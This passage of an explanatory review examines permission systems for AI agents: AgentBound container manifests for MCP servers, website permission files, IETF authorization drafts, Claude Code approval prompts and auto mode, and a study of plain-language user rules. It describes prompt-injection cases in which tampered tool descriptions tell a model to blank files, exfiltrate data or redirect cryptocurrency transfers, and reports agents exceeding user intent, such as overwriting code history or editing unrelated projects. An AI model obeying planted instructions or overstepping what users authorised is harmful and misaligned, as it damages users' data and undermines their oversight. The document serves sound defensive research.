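    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The developer picks the capabilities but can't know which folder each user will want the server to work in. So when the agent starts the server, AgentBound prompts the user to approve a particular folder and choose between read-only and full access. For network access, the user approves particular addresses, though a developer whose server contacts only one online service can write that service's address into the manifest in advance. Anything that changes from run to run, such as a folder, needs the user's approval every time.

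If the agent requests a capability that isn't in the manifest, AgentBound aborts the run. For the file server above, a request to read environment variables would abort the run. The user can't approve such a request by mistake, because users can only approve capabilities listed in the manifest.

### One call that works and one that fails

Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that writes documentation for a software project, using the file server and a second server that fetches web pages. The user gives the file server read-only access to the project's code and write access to a single README file, and lets the second server contact only a documentation site. An attacker has tampered with a tool description, adding instructions to blank every file after reading it and send its contents to an outside site.

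1. The model asks the file server to read a code file. The server runs in a container, a kind of sandbox, where the code folder is read-only, so it can open the file and return the text.
2. Following the planted instructions, the model asks the server to overwrite the file with nothing. The server tries, but the container refuses the change and the file survives.
3. The model asks the second server to send the text to the attacker's site. The container's firewall blocks the connection, because the user approved only the documentation site.

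The manifest alone would not have protected the file, because it includes permission to write. The user protected it by making the code folder read-only, but could still lose the README. Someone who gave full access to the whole project to get through the dialog faster could have lost the code as well.

AgentBound stops a server from writing files if its manifest leaves out that permission, whereas an MCP tool falsely labeled read-only can still delete data. Developers therefore gain nothing by declaring too few permissions, since that only breaks their own product. They can still declare too many, and then the user's choices at start-up are the main protection.

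The barrier is most precise for files, environment variables and outgoing connections. Access to a camera or microphone is either fully allowed or fully blocked, and finer control would need a separate trusted program on the user's computer. The network barrier seems to have two gaps. AgentBound looks up the numerical address of each approved site and allows traffic to that address, so traffic may also reach other sites that share it. It also installs the server's software before turning on the firewall, so malicious code that runs during installation might have unrestricted network access. An attacker who found a flaw in Docker, the program that runs the containers, could bypass the entire barrier.

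### Which capabilities servers need

Existing servers have no such manifests, so Bühler and colleagues built an agent that writes them from a server's code and documentation. GPT-5 mini drafts each manifest five times and gives a reason for every capability. GPT-5, which also has access to the code, then combines the drafts. The software rejects any capability outside the vocabulary, and the server's developer is supposed to review the result.

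The researchers ran the generator on 296 of the most popular MCP servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's. The two runs cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. The table shows the share of servers whose generated manifest included each capability.

| Capability | AgentBound's vocabulary | Nearest Android permission |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing network connections | 83.1% | 90.5% |
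| Reading environment variables | 79.6% | no equivalent |
| Reading files | 74.1% | 50.3% |
| Writing files | 49.3% | 40.8% |

At least 57% of the servers must need both file reading and outgoing connections, since the shares that need each add up to 157%. A server with both can leak files, so the capability names alone are little help in telling risky servers from safe ones. The folders and addresses that the user approves matter much more.

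Android's permission vocabulary fits these servers poorly. The generator gave some of them phone permissions, such as reading text messages, because they control a phone connected to the computer. But they need permission to run commands on the computer itself.

Bühler and colleagues conclude that their vocabulary covers everything real servers need, but comparing it with Android's list is a weak test of this. The comparison could reveal a missing capability only if Android's list included it, and the generator couldn't propose new capabilities. They acknowledge that the vocabulary may not be exhaustive. A server that needs a capability outside the vocabulary would fail until somebody added it.

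### Why 96% agreement leaves many manifests wrong

To check the generator, two of the researchers each read the code of 24 servers and wrote manifests by hand, taking about 20 minutes per server. They compared 17 capabilities for each of the 48 servers, for a total of 816 yes-or-no entries. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 entries, or 96.4%.

However, only 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched the human version completely. Of the other 20 (42%), 14 differed in one entry, four in two, one in three and one in four.

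A manifest is fully correct only if all 17 of its entries are. If each entry independently had a 96.4% chance of being correct, a manifest would have a 0.964^17, or about 54%, chance of being fully correct. About 26 of the 48 manifests would then be fully correct, close to the 28 that the researchers found.

The 96.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities. An empty manifest would agree with the human one on roughly 80% of entries. Of the 29 discrepancies, 23 were capabilities that the generator left out. If these 48 servers are like the rest of the 296, it missed roughly one in seven of the capabilities that the humans listed. Some of the discrepancies may be human mistakes, though, since only one person wrote each manifest.

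When the system enforces a manifest, a developer is likely to notice a missing capability because some feature of the server stops working. The six extra capabilities would cause no failure, so they could remain for years. Omissions can also lead to over-privilege if developers respond by declaring more capabilities than they need, as some Android developers did with permissions to avoid crashes.

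The researchers also posted generated manifests on the GitHub pages of 96 servers and asked the developers to review them. Developers accepted 17, rejected four, were still discussing four and did not respond to the other 71. Bühler and colleagues report 80.9% accuracy, which is 17 of the 21 final verdicts. With so few verdicts, the 95% confidence interval is wide (about 60% to 92%).

One developer objected that the server only contacted online services and didn't need to read files. Another wanted access limited to the environment variables that the server uses, a limit that AgentBound sets when the server starts. No developer reported a missing capability, but the researchers had found 23 omissions in manifests for half of the same 96 servers. Developers who replied that everything was correct may not have checked closely.

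### Attacks stopped and missed

Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that steals the private key a user needs to log in to other computers. Without AgentBound, the server stole the key. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight, including the doctored maps server and a weather server that switched addresses in a similar way. It missed five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only some of them.

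In the successful cases, AgentBound blocked access to a file, command or address outside the server's limits, as designed. So the tests show that the container works, but not what share of real attacks it would stop. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves and one of them answered the approval dialogs.

Standard tests can't yet provide a more independent figure. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, most of them on agent security, and found that none of the ten benchmarks among them tests whether tools exceed their declared scope. The benchmarks don't include permission manifests, so they have no declared scope to test against.

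The container adds little delay. In the researchers' measurements, it added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up. It then added an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac, and about half that on Linux, to operations such as reading a file. A language model's response takes far longer. The dialog about folders is probably a greater burden on users, because it can return on every run. Nobody measured how ordinary users answer it.

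### The right server and the wrong email

One of the attacks that AgentBound missed came from a server that provides the time. Its tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different address whenever it used another server's wallet tool. The time server only supplied this text. The wallet server would then make an ordinary transfer over a connection that its manifest allows, but to the wrong recipient.

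Email has the same problem. The imaginary office assistant's mail server needs a connection to the mail service, and that one capability covers both reading mail and sending it to anyone.

AgentBound would not have prevented Shane Mac's leak either, even if his bank and Slack connectors had been local servers inside containers. Both needed network access, and Mac would have approved both addresses. A manifest of this kind can confine a server to a folder or a network address, but whether the user wanted to send a particular email depends on the recipient, the text and the original request, none of which the container checks.

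### When the website writes the manifest

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest for websites rather than for agents. A website's owner would publish a file called agent-permissions.json, listing what visiting agents may do on the site. The file would not show users what powers their own agent has.

In Marro and colleagues' examples, the rules forbid agents to click certain buttons, limit them to clicking "Post" ten times an hour, and require them to ask a person before following any link. Owners can also write instructions in ordinary language, such as telling agents to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create. A travel site could let agents check for available seats but require a person's approval before payment. AgentBound can't treat these two requests differently, because both go to the same address.

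But the file doesn't force an agent to comply. Marro and colleagues modelled it on robots.txt, a 1994 convention for asking automated crawlers to avoid certain pages of a website. Major search engines have consistently followed it, while programs that collect as much data as possible often ignore it. A cooperative agent's browser could check every click against the rules about buttons and reliably block forbidden clicks. The ordinary-language instructions would go into the model's prompt, and the model might not follow them.

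Marro and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement so that small websites could publish a file without running a login system. Sites could then concentrate on blocking agents that break the rules, which would give agent developers a reason to comply. This seems most plausible for shops and booking sites, which benefit from agents' visits. Sites that depend on advertising have less reason to welcome agents, which don't look at adverts. A malicious site could also hide instructions to the model among the file's rules, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

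### Drafts that would let services check

Several proposals from 2026 would let the service that receives an agent's request check the agent's authority. They are internet drafts, working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a signed statement of what an agent may do, within what limits and for how long. In the draft's example, a travel-booking agent may read, book and pay, with a limit of $500 per transaction. It may contact two named sites, and its authority expires after eight hours. A service that can't evaluate a required limit, such as a spending cap, must reject the statement rather than ignore the limit.

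*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes signed manifests that can grant "email.read" without "email.send", and forbids an agent from passing on authority it doesn't have. A mail service that checked such a manifest could distinguish reading email from sending it, which AgentBound does not.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by people from companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, mostly applies existing standards to agents. The main one is OAuth, which lets a user give one service access to an account on another. Under the draft's rules, clicking "approve" in the agent's own window would not authorise an action unless the server that issues the agent's access confirmed it.

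An IETF draft is not a standard, is valid for at most six months and, according to the IETF's notice on each one, should be cited only as "work in progress". Singla's April version expired in October 2026. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is further along, since an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, but that is still a draft. Kasselman and colleagues also explicitly left out of scope how to turn a request such as "book me a cheap trip" into a spending limit and a list of sites.

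## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Containers can't check whether a user wanted to send a particular email, so many agent products pause before an action and ask the user. Such a prompt is a permission statement about a single action, shown just before it happens. Android's run-time dialogs are similar, but each covers a whole type of access, whereas an agent's prompt often covers one command. Most of the published data on how people answer these prompts is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

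### What a prompt shows and what an answer saves

Anthropic's documentation gives an example of the prompt a user sees before Claude Code tests a program. The prompt shows the command, "npm test", and a short description, "Run the test suite". The user can approve this command once, approve it along with later commands that start the same way, approve it and switch to automated review, or refuse.

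If the user chooses the second option, Claude Code saves the approval as a rule for every future session in the same project, whereas a similar approval for editing files ends with the session. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, a safeguard that Android's permission groups lack.

But users can't always tell from a command what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show just a raw command on one line.

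Users can also write their own rules to allow, ask about or deny actions. A deny rule always overrides the other two, and the software enforces it regardless of the model's output. However, the rule matches the text of a command, so a rule against "git push", which uploads code, does not block the same upload written with an extra option. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox.

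How often prompts appear depends on the permission mode.

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | It edits files in the project folder freely, but still asks about most commands |
| Plan | It normally edits nothing until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in the user's place |
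| Don't ask | It refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | It runs almost everything immediately |

In auto mode, edits inside the project and harmless actions such as reading files mostly go ahead without review. The second model reviews the rest, using the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. A person answering an approval prompt lacks this protection, because the agent writes the description above the buttons.

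Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began opening new sessions in auto mode. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, but Anthropic still told users not to treat it as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rate that high suggests that many users were clicking by reflex. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much.

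The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully. If one request in 100 were harmful, a person who judged every request perfectly would approve 99%, and a person who never looked would approve 100%. Nobody has published the share of Claude Code requests that are harmful, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Users who approve 97% of requests could in principle be rejecting every dangerous one and some harmless ones too. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

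Anthropic contrasts users' 3% rejection rate for prompts with their 39% rejection rate for plans. But the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which people can use to ask for a different design. A programmer may often disagree with a plan without thinking it dangerous.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of users had written a rule allowing some commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that amounted to the same thing. Nearly half of all users had given up most of the protection of prompts if those are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of users with rules.

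Users also turn on full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, newer users did so in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in.

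That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start, and experienced users may give the agent harder tasks. Users also interrupted mostly for reasons related to getting the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied coding sessions from outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and corrected the agent after roughly 46% of their instructions. Correcting the agent afterwards can fix a badly written function, but it can't prevent a password from being leaked.

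*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists better evidence that reviewers check what they approve, including how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors, which testers block before they cause harm. Anthropic ran a planted-error test before it changed the default.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not that it was about permissions. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did not run it, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

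Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two stopped the command, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

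The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, a small gain for interrupting everyone.

Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but part of it could arise because people who approve quickly may get through more prompts and so be overrepresented late in a session.

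Anthropic has an interest in this result. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can work longer, and the company advertises that teams in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also commissioned the test and reported it in the announcement of the new default.

The testers may have been less careful than people would be with their employer's database, because they had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic reports no false-alarm figures for this test, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers would have stopped. Auto mode probably didn't do well by blocking nearly everything, because in an earlier check of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The test also compared auto mode only with ordinary prompts, not with rarer or more informative ones.

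Clearly dangerous commands are also the easy ones for a reviewing model to catch. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them (about nine). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so attentive people can catch such mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

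Data from real sessions are consistent with the August test. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret than the test results because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share data.

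The company also commissioned a test of planted instructions, in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewing model, because only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, where it was switched off. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) agrees that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

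### Tired people or poor prompts

Users can approve an action by mistake even when they aren't fatigued. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so even a careful person has no reason to refuse.

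Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, in a test of four kinds of prompt. The first prompt gave only a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

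| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Connected statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information prevented more than half of the mistakes, though people also refused harmless requests slightly more often. The advantage of the connected statement over the log is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

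Twelve requests are too few to cause much fatigue. The best prompt took twice as long to read as the shortest, and at 100 prompts a day the difference adds up to nearly half an hour, so prompts like it seem practical only if they are rare.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging or exposing files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those 105 cases, and uninformative prompts to 31.

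### What practitioners understand and refuse

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The interviewees mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how the agent chose its actions, when it decided to ask permission or where their data went.

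About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Android users overstated how much they read, and these respondents may have done the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

Practitioners were clearer about what they would refuse. The percentages below are of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions.

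| Request | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full administrative control of the computer | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

By contrast, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the request had clear limits. They also cared whether the action could be undone and whether it fitted the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had stayed within its permissions, so a list of them would not have shown the problem.

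The survey relied on volunteers, some from online forums about agents, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions. Respondents also said what they would refuse, but someone working in bypass mode may never see the request.

Salerno and colleagues warn product designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another approved things without much thought when rushing to deliver work. In a survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. These people may not have decided that the agent deserved more freedom, and someone who approves everything before a deadline may want to be asked again the next day.

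Some systems learn from past approvals. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adapts to its user. In one test, the agent treated a simulated user's 95% approval rate as a preference for fewer check-ins. It then stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans but kept checks on security-sensitive files. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option is more defensible because the user chooses it explicitly, but fatigue can lead a user to choose it, just as it can lead them to approve most requests.

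A refusal can also be ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the user objects to that one command or to the whole approach. After one interviewee rejected several requests from OpenAI's Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. In Claude Code, users can attach a reason to a refusal, which the agent receives before it continues.

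### When a model makes the decisions

Automated review removes most of the prompts, so users see fewer of the agent's actions before they happen. A permission statement then has to describe the reviewer's policy as well as the agent's tools. Anthropic publishes such a policy, with long lists of what auto mode blocks and allows by default. For example, auto mode blocks mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live systems, but allows the agent to install software the project already lists as required.

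The policy can change while the agent's tools stay the same. In March, the default rules blocked uploading code directly to a project's main branch, the version everyone else builds on. By November, they allowed it. A user still relying on the March description would have been wrong about an action that affects their colleagues, so a published policy needs a date and a record of changes.

"Blocked by default" also does not guarantee that an action will be blocked, because a model applies the rule and sometimes gets it wrong. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. It is therefore no longer possible to say exactly which actions the agent can take. A useful statement would separate actions that a sandbox or a missing credential prevents from those that a model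 will probably stop. For the second group, it should give the measured miss rate and the kind of test it came from.

The reviewing model also takes into account what users say the agent may or may not do. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload anything, for example, the model treats that as a reason to block uploads. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and it can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

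Claude Code's built-in controls often can't enforce a project's security rules. Many projects keep written instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in these files with the built-in controls. It estimated that the controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and its human checks suggested that this was too high. A permission rule can block a named command or file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect what the agent is saving. For such rules, users depend on a model's judgement, which they need to know when deciding which accounts and files to connect.

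Users would also need a record of what the agent did. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% wanted lasting logs and 56% wanted finer control over what agents could access. Claude Code lists the actions that auto mode recently blocked, which shows users where the reviewer was too strict. They would have to look through the actions it allowed to find where it was too lenient.

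## An experiment with plain-language rules for everyday users

Most of the research on Claude Code's prompts concerns programmers, who can at least guess what a command will do. Other people may not know what a tool called "modify_event" could change, but they know whether they want an agent to spend their money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such people are better protected if they set a few standing rules in ordinary words before the agent starts. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The list of rules also serves as a short permission statement, with a choice for the user to make on each line.

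### One day with 18 actions

Yan recruited people in the United States through an online testing service, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed 113 of the 121 complete submissions. Each participant supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Yan calls the other seven "overreach" because they went beyond those requests, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants all saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

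The three groups differed in how they made decisions.

- In the first group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, 44 people had automated review. A language model had judged each action before the study, allowing eight and referring ten to the user.
- In the third, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of consequence. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

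The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so users in the first two groups decided on every one. The experiment therefore can't show how standing rules compare with a reviewer that blocks actions itself, as Claude Code's does.

### More overreach, fewer prompts

| Average per person | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
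| Prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

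Assignment to the groups was not fully random. Yan reopened recruitment for the rules group alone after it ended up smaller than the others, and 19 of its 35 members joined that way. The result doesn't depend on these later recruits, since the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the people Yan had assigned at random.

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but most of that reduction didn't come from the users' decisions. Five of the 7.1 prompts saved were for actions outside the four categories, and the users' own "allow" and "never" rules saved only about two prompts per user.

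Total time fell by 12.9 seconds after adjustment, with an interval from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more, so there may have been no saving. The published totals imply that people spent about 31 seconds setting their rules. They wouldn't have to repeat this every day, so the rules might save more time over a week. But a one-day study can't show whether people would keep answering prompts in the same way or go back and change their rules.

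### Where the 148 actions got through

Thirty-five people had four rules each, for a total of 140 rules. There were seven overreach actions per person, which gave 245 chances to stop the assistant. The table shows what happened with those 245 actions.

| Rule | Rules set | Overreach actions covered | Went through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
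| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 actions that went through, only 15 did so without a prompt. For the other 133 (90%), a person saw a description of the action and approved it.

Users who choose "ask" instead of "allow" or "never" postpone the decision until the agent is in the middle of a job and requests permission for a particular action. The 16 of 35 people who chose "ask" for all four categories set up something very close to approving each action.

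People had understandable reasons to choose "ask". Before the simulated day, everyone answered two questions about each category, such as whether an assistant should pay a small fee needed to finish a job and whether it should buy an optional extra nobody had requested. For 66 of the 140 rules, the person had given two different answers, so neither "allow" nor "never" could have matched both, and 53 of those rules became "ask". Another 51 "ask" rules came from people who had answered "ask me first" both times. Only 22 rules came from people who had answered "do it automatically" twice or "never" twice, and 11 of those became the matching rule.

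The few "never" rules had mixed results. Ten of the 16 covered private information, and these blocked 20 overreach actions and no necessary ones. The other six blocked 11 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the user's task required. For example, a rule that forbids all sending stops the assistant from posting about the user's holiday, but also from telling the user's roommate when the user is leaving.

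For private information, all the participants would have been better off choosing "never", at least by Yan's measure. That would have stopped another 36 overreach actions and raised the group's blocking rate from 40% to 54%. But they didn't know what the assistant would ask for later, and in real life an agent often needs private information to be useful.

### Why people with rules approved more

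The large number of "ask" rules explains why the standing rules had little effect, but not why this group did worse than people who had no rules. If its members had approved each kind of action as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost the same as the first group's 60%. Instead, they approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the group with automated review.

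| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
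| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the gap in these approval rates must come from who saw the prompts. Someone with a "never" rule for private information saw no prompts about it, so those who did were probably more relaxed about sharing it. This can't explain the whole result, though, because the overall blocking rate includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

The number of prompts doesn't seem to explain it either, since the group with automated review saw about as many. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already been careful enough, and expected anything really bad to be blocked. Yan didn't ask participants why they approved actions, so this is only a guess. The rules group's opinions, or at least their behaviour, did change. They saw 56 prompts for actions like ones they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and approved 24.

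Also, not every approved action was a failure of protection. "Overreach" here means that the task didn't require the action, and a reasonable person might be happy to have an assistant confirm a flight or buy $12 of insurance. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. Without that call, approval was still 61% in the rules group and 32% in the first group, so one harmless action doesn't explain the difference.

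People felt equally in control in all three groups. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to judge a permission system by asking its users whether they feel in control.

The stakes were imaginary, so people may have approved a lounge pass more freely than they would with their own money. The experiment also compared whole designs, which differed in when people made decisions, how broad those decisions were and who made them. It can't show that writing rules makes people careless, or that rules with different wording or more categories would fail in the same way.

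*Options, Not Clicks* gives some reason to think that narrower rules would do better. Its 16 participants used two interfaces. They granted lasting approval in 13.3% of decisions with the one that offered it only for a whole tool, and in 46.3% with the one that offered it within limits on what the tool could do. So people may be willing to approve messages to a roommate in advance even if they won't do so for all messages. Yan suggests that an agent could notice repeated approvals for one recipient and propose such a rule, which the user would have to confirm. Since tired people approve almost anything, the confirmation would need to get the user to consider the rule before accepting it.

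### Translating tools into consequences

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. Developers give tools technical names, and MCP's labels have no category for spending money. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server. It uses a language model to read each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and to label what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. The program stores these labels and applies the user's rules to every call.

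To test the labels, three people independently classified 120 tools, chosen to include many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. For 69% of those tools, the model's labels for what the tool does were identical to the human labels. For 90%, it got the main action right, though it may have missed a secondary action or added a wrong one. The model would probably do better on an ordinary collection of tools, since these were chosen to be hard.

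On the full set of 120 tools, the model matched the labels exactly for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a search for words such as "delete". Sorting tools into read, write and administrator access, as many services' scopes do, matched only 16.7%. This last result is a problem for consent screens built from scopes, because "write" can cover drafting a note, publishing it or deleting it.

Overstating a tool's power leads at worst to an unnecessary prompt or a blocked action, as with MCP's own labels. But if the model fails to label a tool that deletes things, the user's "never" rule doesn't apply and the agent can go ahead without a prompt. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring the model's uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second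 to 7%. Most of the missed tools still got through because the model was confident it had labeled them correctly.

The model also labelled some difficult tools inconsistently. Yan had it classify ten of them ten times each, and five got more than one action label. Storing the first answer makes the agent's behaviour more predictable but also preserves any mistake in it.

These errors didn't affect the 113 participants, because Yan had assigned the 18 scripted actions to categories by hand. In a real product, they would add to the mistakes people make when approving actions. The model also has to rely on the developer's description, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that at least one in ten such descriptions didn't match the code. Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead the model, and concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

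### Predicting what people would share

If people won't commit to broad rules and get tired of prompts, software could learn to predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried this for requests to share personal data. They recruited 205 people in the United States and analysed answers from 203. Participants imagined they were training a futuristic assistant and decided which data it could give to which tool for jobs such as booking travel or filing taxes. They could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

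One standing rule for "private information" can't capture people's preferences, which varied widely between subjects and also within them. On average, people chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment and 22% of those about finance. For travel, they chose it for 44% of requests for data from a calendar but only 18% of those for data from a cloud drive, which in the study held passport scans and visas.

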